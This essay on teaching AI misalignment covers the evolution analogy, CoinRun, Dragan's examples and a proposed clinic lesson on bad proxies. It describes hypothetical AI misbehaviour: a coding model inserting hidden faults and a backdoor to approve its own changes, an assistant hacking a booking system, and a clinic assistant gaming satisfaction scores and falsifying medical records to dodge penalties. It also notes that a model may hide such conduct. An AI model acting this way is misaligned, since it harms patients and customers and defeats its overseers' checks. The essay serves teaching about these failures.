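A more serious objection is that AI developers have much more control over training than anyone had over evolution. Jakub Kraus (2025) pointed out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and add clever test cases. Christiano thinks animal breeding would be a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want. People have bred dogs to live with humans for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly. Other critics prefer to compare training with how a child learns values, since both adjust the connections that produce behaviour, whereas natural selection can only change genes.

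Yudkowsky and Soares discuss that last difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement on the book's website, and think it makes matters worse. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to lying. Natural selection therefore took a shortcut by producing people who really care about their friends. Training can store far more patterns in a model, so it can produce friendly conversation without that shortcut.

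When both sides can use the same difference, the analogy can't settle the argument, so we need evidence about training itself. One of the book's defenders has argued that the analogy was only meant to show that the link between what a system is trained on and what it ends up wanting is complicated. Evolution does illustrate that, and so does CoinRun, which has the advantage of involving a real AI system. *IABIED Book Review* says it is unfortunate that the book doesn't seem to mention such cases. A teacher could start with CoinRun and then bring in contraception to show that the same thing can happen to a mind that fully understands what evolution selected for.

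### Advice from people who explain the subject

Dragan began working on alignment in 2015, when the paperclip example was becoming popular. She now talks about "optimized misalignment", in which developers train a model towards a goal that isn't quite what people want, the model becomes good at pursuing that goal in new situations, and its actions then affect the world in ways nobody wanted.

In her main example, developers reward a coding model whenever they accept a change it wrote. The model learns to write changes that get accepted, including some with faults that reviewers can't easily see. Later, the developers trust it enough to let it run experiments without checking everything it does. It can now earn more reward by slipping in a weakness that lets it approve its own changes. She said the result is lots of code changes, "kinda like lots of paper clips".

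People often ask Dragan how a model could be clever enough to do this and yet too dumb to know that nobody wants it. In 2015, she had a similar worry, that a robot told to clean a room might knock down a carefully built house of cards. Today's models would know better, so she now worries that the developers' reward doesn't include what the model knows. She adds that a model that knows people would object has a reason to hide what it's doing, while one that doesn't know will probably act openly and give people a chance to correct it.

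Dragan's everyday examples are easy to borrow. In one, someone asks an assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system, replaces another customer's name with the user's, and gets a thumbs-up. The request was reasonable, and the result looks like excellent service. Dragan had more trouble illustrating a harmful option that never comes up in training. Her best example was a machine that makes people happy with "rosy-eyed glasses". She apologised that it sounded like science fiction and asked for a better one. She says that going through the steps in order "seems to resonate" with people, which is useful experience but doesn't test what they learn.

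Patrick McDonald raises a different worry in *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*. Beginners often assume that intelligence brings a moral sense with it, so they may hear the paperclip story as one about a machine that turns evil. McDonald suggests preparing people for that story with an example about six rooks at Puy du Fou, a French theme park. Staff taught the rooks to put litter in a box that gave them a treat for each piece, but some began dropping in bits of wood instead. Nobody expects a rook to care about tidiness, so the listener looks for the fault in the reward. McDonald then asks what would happen if a far more intelligent agent had the same kind of reward.

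The rooks are a charming example of a plausible reward, but Dragan's answer reveals a flaw in it. McDonald says the birds "don't know any better", but a model that rewrites somebody's restaurant booking probably does. A learner who has heard only about the rooks may think more intelligence would solve the problem.

One LessWrong user avoids reusing old metaphors. Every metaphor misleads people in some way, but when a listener hears several, the mistakes tend to cancel out, leaving something closer to the intended meaning. This user thought that always repeating "maximize paperclips" had helped spread the factory version of the story.

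The suggestion fits the evidence that people learn more from comparing cases. But the metaphors correct each other only if they mislead people in different ways. Examples about stamps or digits of pi have the same faults as the paperclip example. The rooks and the restaurant booking make a better pair, because only one of the two agents knows what people want.

### Matching the example to the purpose

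No single example does everything a teacher might want, so it helps to decide on the purpose first.

| Purpose | Example | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a capable machine could have a worthless goal | Paperclips | An argument that such a machine is possible, such as Armstrong's about the oracle |
| Explain instrumental convergence | Paperclips, then Gallow's agent that fetches milk | How much depends on a goal with no limit and nothing to weigh against it |
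| Teach people to spot a bad proxy | The health-care algorithm or the GPT-4o update | A proxy that works well |
| Show that training can produce an accidental goal | CoinRun, then contraception | Ways in which developers have more control than evolution had |
| Show how plausible errors could add up to a catastrophe | Christiano's police service | Reasons why people might be unable to turn back |
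| Argue about probability | No story. Use failure rates and training experiments | How researchers chose the cases, and whether they resemble ordinary use |

Writers most often go wrong by using an example from one row for a purpose in another. For instance, they may cite the paperclip machine as evidence that a catastrophe is likely, or the racing boat as evidence that it's unlikely, but neither example shows how likely a catastrophe is.

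### A lesson about a clinic

The proposed lesson below is meant to teach people to spot a bad proxy, but nobody has tested it. It uses one setting throughout so that learners can see what changes when the reward becomes more plausible.

A teacher could start with everyday proxies from Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. Learners could then suggest a way to raise each number without improving education or health, such as tying a step counter to a dog.

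Learners then hear about a clinic whose AI assistant answers patients' messages, books appointments and arranges routine prescriptions. The clinic tries three rewards for the assistant in turn. For each one, learners write down what the clinic wants, how the assistant might earn the reward without achieving that, and a test that would reveal the failure. They do this before any discussion so that everyone commits to a prediction.

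| Reward | True objective | Likely failure | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each paperclip the assistant orders | Patients get the care they need | It orders paperclips and ignores patients | Look at almost anything it does |
| One point for each thank-you message | The same | It asks for thanks, or splits one answer into five | Compare the number of thank-yous with the number of problems solved |
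| The average score in a patient satisfaction survey | The same | It tells patients what they want to hear and gives them what they ask for | Send it a patient for whom the right answer is unwelcome |

The paperclip version takes about a minute to explain. Learners laugh and can predict the failure without thinking about what a clinic is for. The thank-you version takes a little more thought because gratitude is a real sign of good service. But its most likely failures still look odd, and a manager who read a few conversations would wonder why the assistant kept asking for thanks.

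The satisfaction survey is a measure that a real clinic might well use, and some simple arithmetic shows how it could mislead the manager. Suppose 1,000 patients contact the assistant in a month. For 900 of them, the right answer is also the one they want, and they give it 4.5 out of 5. The other 100 have colds and want antibiotics, which don't work against the viruses that cause colds. They give a score of 2.5 if the assistant refuses and 4.5 if it agrees. An assistant that gives the right answer every time gets an average score of

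(900 × 4.5 + 100 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 4.3

An assistant that always agrees gets 4.5. The clinic's score has gone up, and 100 patients have received a useless drug.

More surveys wouldn't reveal the problem, because the patients who got the wrong treatment are satisfied. A doctor could read conversations at random and compare them with the medical records. One conversation in ten is bad, so a doctor who recognises every bad one would have to read 29 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a learner could expose the failure in a single conversation by giving the assistant an imaginary patient who has a cold and insists on antibiotics.

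To think of that patient, a learner has to say what the clinic wants apart from high satisfaction scores, work out when those scores don't reflect good care, and find a check that doesn't depend on the patient's approval. The paperclip version requires none of this. The satisfaction version also shows why a sensible manager would approve the reward, since it favours the right answer for nine patients out of ten.

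Another round could address the impression that the next update will fix everything. The clinic now deducts points whenever the assistant arranges antibiotics for a cold, and learners predict what happens next. The assistant could record the cold as a bacterial infection. The patient would still get antibiotics and the assistant would lose no points, but the medical records doctors use to check its work would now be wrong too. After two or three such repairs, the class could discuss how the clinic would know when it had run out of good ones, which is Christiano's argument applied to one small business.

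If there is time, the teacher could suppose that doctors score every training answer perfectly, but every urgent case in training happens to involve pain. The assistant might learn to treat pain as the sign of an emergency and fail to recognise a painless stroke. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, and it shows that even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee the right goal.

Learners should also see a reward that is good enough, so that they don't start rejecting every measure. Suppose the clinic rewards the assistant for sending each message to the right department, and staff return any message that reaches them by mistake. The measure isn't perfect, but staff can recognise a misdirected message at once and have good reason to report it.
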